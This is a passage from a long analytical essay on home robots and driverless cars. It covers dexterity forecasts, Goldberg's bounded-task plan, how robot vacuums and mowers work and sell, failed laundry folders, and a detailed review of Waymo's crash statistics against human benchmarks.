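Brooks's forecast that a profitable humanoid is more than ten years away depends partly on touch and partly on his long-standing rule that a new technique takes at least ten years to go from a laboratory demonstration to a robot that people use. The forecast could therefore be right even if cameras prove to be enough. In January 2026 Brooks added that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it might improve markedly before then. Later that year, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he kept to an older prediction that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

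Holson has changed his view further. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He still expects getting from a good video to a product to take a long time, as it did for Waymo. Roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, say that learning for manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015, when impressive demonstrations persuaded many companies that they were almost finished.

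Brooks is more hopeful about grippers that don't imitate hands. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so a robot needs little sense of touch once it has chosen where to place the cup. He thinks camera data alone may be enough to train such a robot. Suction grippers have improved while jointed fingers, by his account, have not. Companies that ship goods through automated warehouses now choose plastic bags that the suction won't tear.

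## The case for one bounded task at a time: robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers

Suction grippers work well in warehouses partly because people have kept the job simple. On the bounded-task view, robots generally become ordinary products when their makers limit the task, the place and the possible harm.

Brooks favors robots that do one bounded task at a time. The robots in wide use today do specific jobs in specific situations, and their appearance reflects those jobs, as Fernholz explains in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*. Brooks likes to say that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do. People expect a disc-shaped robot to clean floors, but they expect a humanoid to do everything a person can, and will be disappointed if it can only fold towels. He expects robots in the coming decades to have wheels and several arms, and probably not to be general-purpose.

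### Goldberg's prescription

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who doubts that robots can learn precise hand movements from flat video, has turned this view into a plan. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. The problem is circular, because training such a model requires recordings of robots handling many objects in many places, and the robots that could supply them don't exist yet.

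Goldberg proposes starting with a job such as sorting parcels, in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't. Engineers make the robot reliable enough to sell. The company then uses the data it records on the job to improve it and later to teach it a related skill. Because customers pay for the robot's time, this is much cheaper than hiring people to guide robots by remote control. Eight hours of remote control yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

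The first step depends on what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers split the problem into modules and use known geometry and physics wherever they can. For example, inverse kinematics calculates which joint angles will put a gripper at a chosen point, and a Kalman filter combines a series of noisy measurements into a best estimate of where something is. Engineers can test or replace each module separately, and they add learned models where those help. Goldberg has heard that Waymo combines engineering and learned models this way, which fits Waymo's warnings about relying on a single network.

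His other example is Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of robot data, or about seven seconds per parcel. Ambi has since moved on to stacking parcels, which Goldberg says is very different from sorting them. He co-founded the company, so he is recommending his own business plan, but he also has better evidence than most people that its first steps work. Those steps are still far from household tasks such as cooking.

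For the plan to work, a narrow robot has to pay for itself, and its use has to lead to wider skills. Either can happen without the other. Robot vacuum cleaners are a good test of both because they have been on sale since 2002.

### How a robot vacuum cleaner works

The early Roombas had almost no information about the rooms they cleaned. A loose bumper at the front closed a switch when it hit something, and the robot backed off and turned. Infrared sensors underneath shone light at the floor and measured the reflection. At the top of a staircase the reflection disappeared, so the robot stopped before it went over the edge. Other sensors detected when a wheel dropped, as it does when someone picks the robot up.

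The robot had no map, so it covered the floor with a mix of spirals, stretches along the wall and straight runs that ended in a turn at a more or less random angle. This worked because the robot had time to sweep the room's area several times over. Suppose it cleans a strip 17 centimetres wide and moves at 30 centimetres a second (both values are illustrative). It then sweeps about 3 square metres a minute, so it sweeps the area of a 20-square-metre room in six and a half minutes, though some of that is floor it has already cleaned. If its passes fall at random, the share of the floor it has missed after sweeping *k* times the room's area is about e^(−k). That is 37 per cent after one room's worth of sweeping, 5 per cent after three, and less than 1 per cent after five, which takes just over half an hour.

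Missing 5 per cent of a floor hardly matters. If the misses are random, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of cleaning any missed patch tomorrow, and nobody is hurt in the meantime. A driverless car that noticed 95 per cent of pedestrians would be a catastrophe. (Real misses are less random than this, since a robot that can't fit under the sofa will miss the same patch every day.)

Later models make a map. Some use a laser to measure the distance to the walls and furniture in many directions, while others use a camera to track fixed features of the room. Because its wheels slip and its estimate of how far it has gone drifts, the robot has to work out its position and the room's layout at the same time, which engineers call simultaneous localisation and mapping. It corrects the estimate by matching what it senses now against the map so far. With a map, the robot can clean in neat rows, return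 to its dock and stay out of a room when its owner tells it to.

Cameras have also made the robots better at avoiding clutter. *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026) reports that the top Roomba of 2026 maps with a laser and uses cameras to avoid obstacles. BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* describes a recent model from the Chinese company Roborock that tried to drive over the cat's bowls on its first trip round the reviewer's home, then learned not to. Roborock says this robot can avoid objects as small as two centimetres wide and tall, although it recognises colourful cables more easily than black ones.

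A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to grasp anything or know what it is picking up, since a grain of rice and a grain of sand both belong in the dustbin. It will occasionally suck up an earring, but it rarely has to make the kind of judgement a tidying robot would, such as whether to keep a receipt left on the worktop. If it gets stuck under a chair, it switches off and waits, and the only harm is that the floor isn't fully cleaned that day.

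### What people buy, and what happened to iRobot

The vacuum cleaner has met the first half of Goldberg's plan. Sales of consumer robots rose by 37 per cent in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In the second quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums worth $3.89 billion, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026). That is about $490 each.

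IDC counted 11.205 million household cleaning robots of all kinds in the same quarter, 21.5 per cent more than a year earlier. About 3.3 million of these were not vacuum cleaners. They included lawnmowers, whose sales were still growing fast, and swimming-pool cleaners, according to 每日经济新闻's *机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). Pool cleaners fit the pattern well, because a pool has walls all round and contains very little a robot could break.

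iRobot, the company that created this market, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 14 December 2025 with about $190 million of debt. Knauth reports in *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot's sale to Chinese manufacturer* that cheaper competitors, including the Chinese company Ecovacs, had put it under pressure and that American tariffs had cost it $23 million that year. Amazon had earlier tried to buy iRobot for $1.4 billion but gave up after European and American competition authorities objected. According to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*, the takeover by its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took effect on 23 January 2026 and left shareholders with nothing for their shares.

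iRobot still had 42 per cent of the American market when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Roomba bites the dust* (Liebergall, 2025), and it released five new models there the following July. But its rivals offered better navigation for the price. Fernholz writes that Chinese robots with laser sensors eventually supplanted the Roomba, which had relied on cameras.

This is some evidence against the second half of Goldberg's plan. iRobot had been selling robots to households for longer than its rivals, so if data from use gave a company a lasting advantage, iRobot should have had one. The test is imperfect because the early Roombas had no internet connection and could not send data back. Still, a better sensor and a lower price seem to have mattered more than experience.

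Competition also makes it harder to fund robots that can do more chores. *성장 격차 벌어지는 글로벌 '로청' 시장…3Q 로보락 홀로 매출·이익 30%↑* (류, 2026) describes a maturing market in which Roborock was the only major maker to increase both sales and profits in the third quarter of 2026. It earned 479 million yuan on sales of 5.6 billion, a margin of about 8.5 per cent. Ecovacs's sales also rose from a year earlier, but its profit fell sharply, and Dreame began to restructure. Companies under this pressure may prefer improving their mops to developing a robot that might empty the dishwasher in ten years.

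The larger problem is that robot vacuums collect data only about rolling across floors. If every one shipped in that quarter ran for an hour a day, together they would add about 900 years of experience every day. In under four months they would pass the 100,000 years that Goldberg estimates a person would need to read what a large language model learned from. But even that much data wouldn't help developers teach a robot something the vacuums never do, such as grasping a cup.

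Household data are also more private than most driving data. Roombas make maps of their owners' homes, and Knauth reports that the American government said it might review the sale to Picea under rules on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data, though it did not name a specific concern. A robot that recorded everything its hands did in a bedroom would probably raise more objections than one that recorded the floor plan.

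### Mowers, which carry blades

Robots don't have to be harmless to spread. A robot lawnmower does much the same job as a robot vacuum, but with spinning blades, outdoors, where children and animals may be on the grass. Makers have had to control that danger, and robot mowers have been on sale since the 1990s, longer than the Roomba.

The first problem is to keep the mower on the lawn. In the older system, the owner pegs a wire round the edge of the grass, and the charging station sends a weak, pulsed current through it. The current produces a magnetic field that points in opposite directions inside and outside the loop. Coils in the mower detect the field, so the mower can turn round when it reaches the wire. Many of these mowers wander inside the loop, as early Roombas wandered around a room, because a later run can cover any spot they miss.

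Newer mowers often use satellite positioning instead. An ordinary receiver can be wrong by several metres, which is too inaccurate to keep a mower out of a pond, so these mowers use a second receiver at a fixed point in the garden. Both receivers have nearly the same errors. The fixed one can calculate its errors because it doesn't move, and it sends corrections that let the mower locate itself to within a few centimetres. Trees and walls can block or reflect the signals, so many models also use cameras or lasers.

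The newer method, satellite positioning, saves the owner from laying a boundary wire, but its failures can be harder to detect. If a spade cuts the wire, the signal disappears and the mower stops. A reflected satellite signal can give the mower a wrong position that looks valid, so the software has to check it against other sensors. Driverless cars also need such checks, but at much higher speeds.

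Several simple mechanisms protect people from the blades. The blades stop when someone lifts the mower or when it tips too far. They sit underneath the body, well back from its edge, so that a foot touches the shell first. Many models have small blades that pivot on a disc and fold back when they hit something solid, which does less damage than a rigid bar. An international standard for battery-powered robot mowers, IEC 60335-2-107, covers hazards of this kind. It can be specific because a mower does one known job in a roughly known place. A standard for a robot that might do any chore would be much harder to write.

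These protections can miss a small foot that slides under the edge of a mower without lifting or tilting it. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest has repeatedly criticised mowers that could injure children. The usual advice is to keep children and pets off the lawn while the mower is working. Calculating an injury rate would require both a complete list of injuries and the total hours of mowing, which are equivalent to rider-only miles for driverless cars.

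The Danish hedgehog researcher Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues tested the danger to animals more directly in a study published in 2021. They ran 18 models of robot mower into dead hedgehogs and examined the damage. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the youngest animals, which weighed less than 200 grams. With larger hedgehogs, some mowers caused severe injuries, while others consistently did no damage. The safer ones tended to have pivoting blades, front-wheel drive, and a skid plate, which is a disc beneath the blades that keeps them from touching whatever the mower runs over.

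The hedgehogs in the experiment were dead and couldn't run away, so it shows what a collision does but not how often one happens. Live hedgehogs often stay where they are when threatened, though, and Rasmussen's group later tested their reactions to a mower with its blades disabled. The group has also worked on a standard safety test that uses dummy hedgehogs. I think the most useful result is that the models differed, even though all 18 did the same bounded job. A small task therefore doesn't make a robot safe by itself, but it does make safety much easier to test, because the researchers could put every machine through the same collision.

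Cologne and other German cities have banned robot mowers from running at night, when hedgehogs are active. Driverless taxis have similar operating limits, but here the city imposes the limit instead of the manufacturer. The ban also moves mowing into the hours when children are most likely to be in the garden. A mower that could reliably recognise both children and hedgehogs would not need this compromise, but recognising a small animal in long grass is harder than staying inside a boundary wire.

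### A vacuum cleaner with an arm

In 2025 Roborock began selling the Saros Z70, a vacuum cleaner that can pick things up. A folding arm with five joints comes out of the top of the disc and lifts an object off the floor, and the robot carries it to a storage box or another place the owner has chosen. This is very close to the next step that Goldberg recommends. The company had already sold large numbers of a reliable robot that did one job, and it added one related skill for the same rooms and customers.

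The arm works only within narrow limits. Roborock rates it for 300 grams, the weight of the wet glass discussed earlier, though BGR reports that it can bear about 700. At the time of the review it could pick up rolled-up socks, small towels, crumpled tissues, paper balls and one style of slipper. It could not recognise or grab socks on a carpet, and it might miss a sock lying flat. It also had trouble with black objects, which absorb the light from its sensors, and shiny ones, which reflect it badly. Roborock advised the reviewer not to put the storage box against a wall or furniture.

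In *We Tried It*, Rodriguez wanted to stop having to pick up a dozen cat toys before cleaning the floor of a small New York flat. That was a sensible wish, but toy mice were not among the objects that Roborock said its robot could identify. Household robots in general have this problem, because owners want help with whatever is on the floor and a maker can promise only that the robot will handle the things it has been prepared for.

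Reviewers liked the idea more than the result. In the BGR reviewer's home, the arm picked up a napkin and put away flip-flops, but so slowly that the reviewer found it quicker to tidy up by hand. Gizmodo's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* criticised the arm for failing to sort items. The arm also made the robot worse at vacuuming. According to *Roborock Saros Z70 vs Saros 10R*, by the product-testing site RTINGS, the Z70 is a modified version of another Roborock model, the Saros 10R, with a much smaller dustbin and brush to make room for the arm. RTINGS considers the Saros 10R the better vacuum cleaner.

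The plain model also cost over $1,000 less at the time of BGR's review, when the Z70 was $2,599. The Gadgeteer's *Robot Vacuum Picks Up Your Socks With a Mechanical Arm* later listed the Z70 at $1,299.99. Electronics often get cheaper, so the price cut doesn't prove that sales were poor, but a product in high demand would probably have kept more of its premium.

This pair of robots is about as close to a controlled experiment as the market offers. They have the same maker, work in the same rooms and share most of their machinery, and differ mainly in that one has to handle objects. That robot could already move around the home reliably, but not handle even a short list of light, soft things as well. This supports the view that manipulation is a separate difficulty, though it is only weak evidence about what better robots could do. Physical Intelligence's machines have managed much harder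 tasks with larger arms and far more computing, whereas Roborock had to fit its arm inside a disc eight centimetres high.

TechRadar's *I grilled the biggest robot vacuum brands about what's next for robovacs* describes other manufacturers that still plan to add limbs, from small arms to humanoid helpers. These companies have factories, shops and millions of customers, which most humanoid start-ups lack. If an arm on a vacuum cleaner became good enough to leave switched on, it would begin to collect data on handling objects, which ordinary vacuums never will, and this would properly test Goldberg's plan in the home.

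### Why laundry folders failed

A small task and a low risk of harm do not seem to be enough to make a robot succeed commercially. A machine that folds clothes would do one job in one place, and the worst likely accident would be a ruined shirt, yet nobody seems to sell a successful one. At least two companies have tried. One of them, the Japanese company Seven Dreamers, developed Laundroid, a cabinet the size of a large fridge that used cameras and robot arms to sort and fold clothes. It took several minutes per item, and its planned price was about $16,000. The company went bankrupt in 2019.

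FoldiMate, a start-up with a cheaper design, left most of the difficult handling to the owner, who clipped each shirt to the front of the machine, which then pulled it in and folded it. But picking a shirt out of the basket, straightening it and clipping it in place is already much of the work of folding it. The company hoped to charge about $1,000, roughly the price of a top Roomba today, but closed without bringing the machine to a mass market.

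The vacuum cleaner's low risk of harm can't fully explain its success, because the folding machines were also harmless and failed, while mowers are dangerous and sell well. Price can't fully explain it either. People who buy good vacuum cleaners could have afforded FoldiMate's target price, and the average price of a robot vacuum rose by 7.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to 박, while the wider market for cleaning robots kept growing. Price still matters a great deal when buyers choose between two robots that both work, as iRobot found. It must also matter for a humanoid such as NEO, which costs as much as forty average vacuum cleaners.

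Help from owners explains more. The Gadgeteer notes that people still pick up their own socks before the vacuum runs. They also move cables and shut doors, doing the manipulation that the robot can't. A driverless taxi company can't have the streets cleared before each trip. But preparation is worthwhile only when it takes much less time than the chore. Clearing a floor might take two minutes and save half an hour of vacuuming, whereas clipping up a shirt saves only a few seconds of folding. FoldiMate relied on its owners as much as the Roomba does, but it would have saved them far less time.

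I think robot vacuum cleaners, mowers and pool cleaners have succeeded mainly because their tasks are easy. They travel over a surface and do the same thing to every part of it. They never have to grasp an object, and they can correct a mistake by coming back later. This partly supports the bounded-task view, since somebody had to find those tasks and build cheap machines for them. It also suggests that such tasks are limited in number, since most other chores involve grasping objects.

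Narrow robots that handle objects can still pay for themselves in a warehouse, as Ambi's do, because the work never runs out. A household that folds fifty pieces of clothing a week would give a machine working at Ambi's speed about six minutes of work, and the expensive arm would stand idle for the rest of the week. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots could be valuable without matching human dexterity, and the idle arm is a good reason to take this seriously. An arm that could also load the dishwasher and pick up the toys, even clumsily, would be much more likely to be worth its price. A general-purpose robot therefore makes more economic sense in a home, even though a narrow one is easier to engineer.

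## How safe driverless cars have been

A clumsy home robot could be worth its price, but only if it doesn't hurt anyone. Driverless taxis offer the best evidence on whether a machine can work unsupervised among the public and do little harm, because Waymo publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars have driven. Its latest data cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

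| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from the benchmark, 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and count injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo.

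The most impressive of these numbers, the 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, is based on very few crashes. At 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 over the same distance. A 95 per cent reduction leaves about three, and the rates for each city suggest that one happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. A count that small can vary a lot by chance. The usual 95 per cent range for an observed count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

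For crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives about 182, compared with an expected 1,023. The difference is the 841 injury crashes that Waymo (2026) estimates it has prevented, though the individual crashes can't be identified.

At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92 per cent. That also implies about three crashes, so the count seems not to have risen over the last 100 million of those miles. It may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police report and marks the case "unknown" until then. The most recent months could therefore look safer than they were.

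Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier stage of this research, covering 56.7 million rider-only miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. There were 91 per cent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). There were also 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, but this estimate rested on about two crashes where people would have had twelve, and the true reduction could have been anywhere from roughly 40 per cent to almost 100. Later data covering nearly five times as many miles have made the estimate much firmer.

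### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Raw crash counts are close to useless for judging how safe driverless cars have been. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists more than 464 incidents reported to the federal regulator by August of that year, but companies had to report almost any contact, however slight, until the rules changed in June 2025. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour, and people seldom call the police about a bump like that.

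Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which both kinds of record capture better. To calculate the human crash rate, it divides the number of police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate by official estimates of the miles people drive there. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis mostly use. This excludes freeway driving by both people and taxis, so the results don't measure how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways.

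Waymo adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes upwards because American drivers don't report about 32 per cent of them to the police. It divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The conclusion doesn't depend on this correction. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

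Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose, for illustration, that people have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is three. If the taxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the benchmark should be five. The method can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark understates their advantage.

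A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones. Critics who instead compare Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile inadvertently cut the human benchmark nearly in half, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

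Police databases leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo does too. This keeps the counts consistent, but it can miss harm that a driverless car causes without contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an example. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The crash would not have counted even on an ordinary street, because nothing touched the Waymo.

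### An outside check

An obvious objection to this research is that Waymo's employees did it. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, said in January 2026 that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless safety. He wanted the raw data, and experiments that control for factors such as weather and road conditions. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports Liu's view and that Waymo responded by pointing to the crash and location data it lets anyone download.

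Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo had raised the figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead lowered the driverless figure by counting only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read every federal crash narrative from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that only 22 per cent of 736 incidents met that standard, even when they included doubtful cases.

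This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The method involves judgement, and Waymo still supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. Still, their method could easily have produced a different answer from Waymo's, and its result for injury crashes was within one percentage point of the company's own.

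The results differ more between cities. The study found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that uneven police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. That seems likely, because human drivers in San Francisco had the lowest reported crash rate of the four areas, which would be odd for such a dense city if police recorded minor crashes the same way everywhere.

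San Francisco also shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The 32 per cent correction explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. The estimated reductions, 90 and 76 per cent, are much closer than the benchmarks because the institute's stricter test also excluded many of the minor injuries in Waymo's crashes. The evidence for a reduction is secure, but the exact percentage for a single city is unreliable.

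Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't involve police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general. The same research also compared them with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, to address the complaint that new taxis have an unfair advantage over people's old cars. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, according to Waymo.

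### Why rear-end crashes fell less

Among injury crashes, Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected, and they now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Rear-end crashes that set off an airbag were only 41 per cent below the expected number.

Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes in which a Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 per cent less often than they hit a human driver's car, but with only 13 such crashes, the difference could be due to chance. A driverless car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it can do little about a distracted driver behind it.

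More recent crashes fit this explanation. Understanding AI reviewed 78 injury or airbag crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and found that 48 began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In a couple of others, the Waymo may have braked for no good reason, which would make it partly at fault. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might plausibly share the blame, a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo wrote the accounts of these crashes, and an outside witness might have described a few of them differently.

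The largest gain came at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with an expected 404. Most of its safety therefore comes from seeing other road users early and staying out of their way. The same ability helps any robot that moves around people, such as a vacuum cleaner or a delivery robot, but it helps much less with a robot that has to hand someone a hot drink.

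### Average drivers, slow streets and empty cars

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so Streetsblog USA's complaint that the bar is low is fair. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo uses a stricter standard in some of its simulations, an imaginary driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's injury record, they would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver. Some people may well manage that, but a taxi passenger can't choose to share the road only with them.

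A better objection is that, as Liu points out, Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the comparison removes the worst of the mismatch, but the human figures still include fast main roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data, none of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, but at least a fifth of the human crashes did. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8 per cent for people. Weighting by location corrects for some of this but can't separate a fast road from the quiet street beside it. Since speed makes injuries worse, the 95 per cent reduction in serious injuries may partly reflect slower roads.

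Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry, would expect lower occupancy alone to cut harm to occupants to a third of an ordinary taxi's. He assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5, while a taxi with a driver carries one person half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5.

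Crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample were less likely to hurt anyone when the Waymo was empty. 81 per cent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of crashes with someone inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less, and aren't just crashing with fewer people inside.

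Empty miles also matter because passengers care about risk per trip, not per mile. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, it would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64 per cent below the benchmark. That figure is fairer for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive their own car. Koopman also warns that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could increase total driving, so that deaths per person might not fall even if deaths per mile did. At a fifth of the human crash rate, however, driving would have to grow about fivefold to cancel the benefit.

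### Deaths

The data don't show much about deaths, because human drivers rarely have fatal crashes and Waymo has had very few. Two people died in crashes involving its driverless cars in 2025. In San Francisco on 19 January, a speeding Tesla ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another vehicle struck the rider less than a second later and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). According to these accounts, other drivers started all three crashes.

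(The best-known death in the industry's history was different. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but it had a human supervisor at the wheel, so it was not driverless in the sense used here.)

Zipper reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had two deaths in 127 million miles, or one for every 64 million, which is worse than the American average of about one for every 80 million. But if those are still the only two deaths in Waymo's five reporting areas, the figure to June 2026 is one for every 136 million miles, which is much better than average. The comparison isn't yet much use, because it can reverse in nine months without another death.

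Raifman's comparison also has the units problem described earlier, because a fatal crash between two cars counts against both in a vehicle-based rate but adds only one death to the national figure. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer match. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human-driven ones, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer being in fatal crashes over that distance. This is weak evidence that they are safer, but the slower streets could explain some of the difference. Waymo and Koopman agree that it is too early to tell, and Koopman thinks a clear answer would take around two billion miles.

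For now, the case that driverless cars prevent deaths relies on less direct evidence. Speeding, drunk driving and phone use are leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's software does none of these. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive because a car that obeys the speed limit never starts many of these crashes. The second is more informative, though it relies on Waymo's simulator.

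### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman's deepest disagreement with Waymo would remain even if the company proved that its cars saved lives. He and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that, besides causing less harm on average, a driverless car must avoid driving negligently and must not shift risk onto people who are already vulnerable. Thirty years of careful driving would not excuse a person for illegally passing a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars did pass stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025.

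The argument is right that an average can improve while one group does worse, and that a company can fix a dangerous fault without taking every car off the road. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make it unlikely that any of those groups is less safe, but they don't rule out harm to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or children getting off a bus. The argument is mostly about what a company owes the public after it finds a fault, and gives no reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers.

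This objection would apply even more strongly to a home robot. If a robot prevented dozens of falls by keeping the stairs clear but once gave a toddler a knife, its owners would probably not care that it had made the home safer on average.

Koopman also doubts that a past average applies to new software. He told Zipper that a bad update could turn a safe car into a "death machine" within days, with no warning to the public, and he wants companies to reset the count of miles after a major update. Waymo answers that it tests every release and that recent miles count most in the average because the fleet has grown quickly. More than a third of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. Resetting the count would be safer in principle, but a company that updates its software often would never accumulate enough miles to learn anything about rare crashes. Publishing separate results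 for each major version would be a sensible compromise, but Waymo doesn't yet do this.

### What other companies publish

Waymo's average doesn't apply to its competitors either, which have different sensors, software and rules for when to stop. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the cars they studied. American companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but don't have to report mileage, and Waymo is the only one that voluntarily reports enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

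| Company | Driverless mileage | Crash records |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Published by area | Federal reports with narratives |
| Tesla | Occasional totals | Federal reports with the narratives blacked out |
| Zoox | Too little to calculate a rate | Federal reports with narratives |
| Apollo Go (China) | Company totals | No public data |

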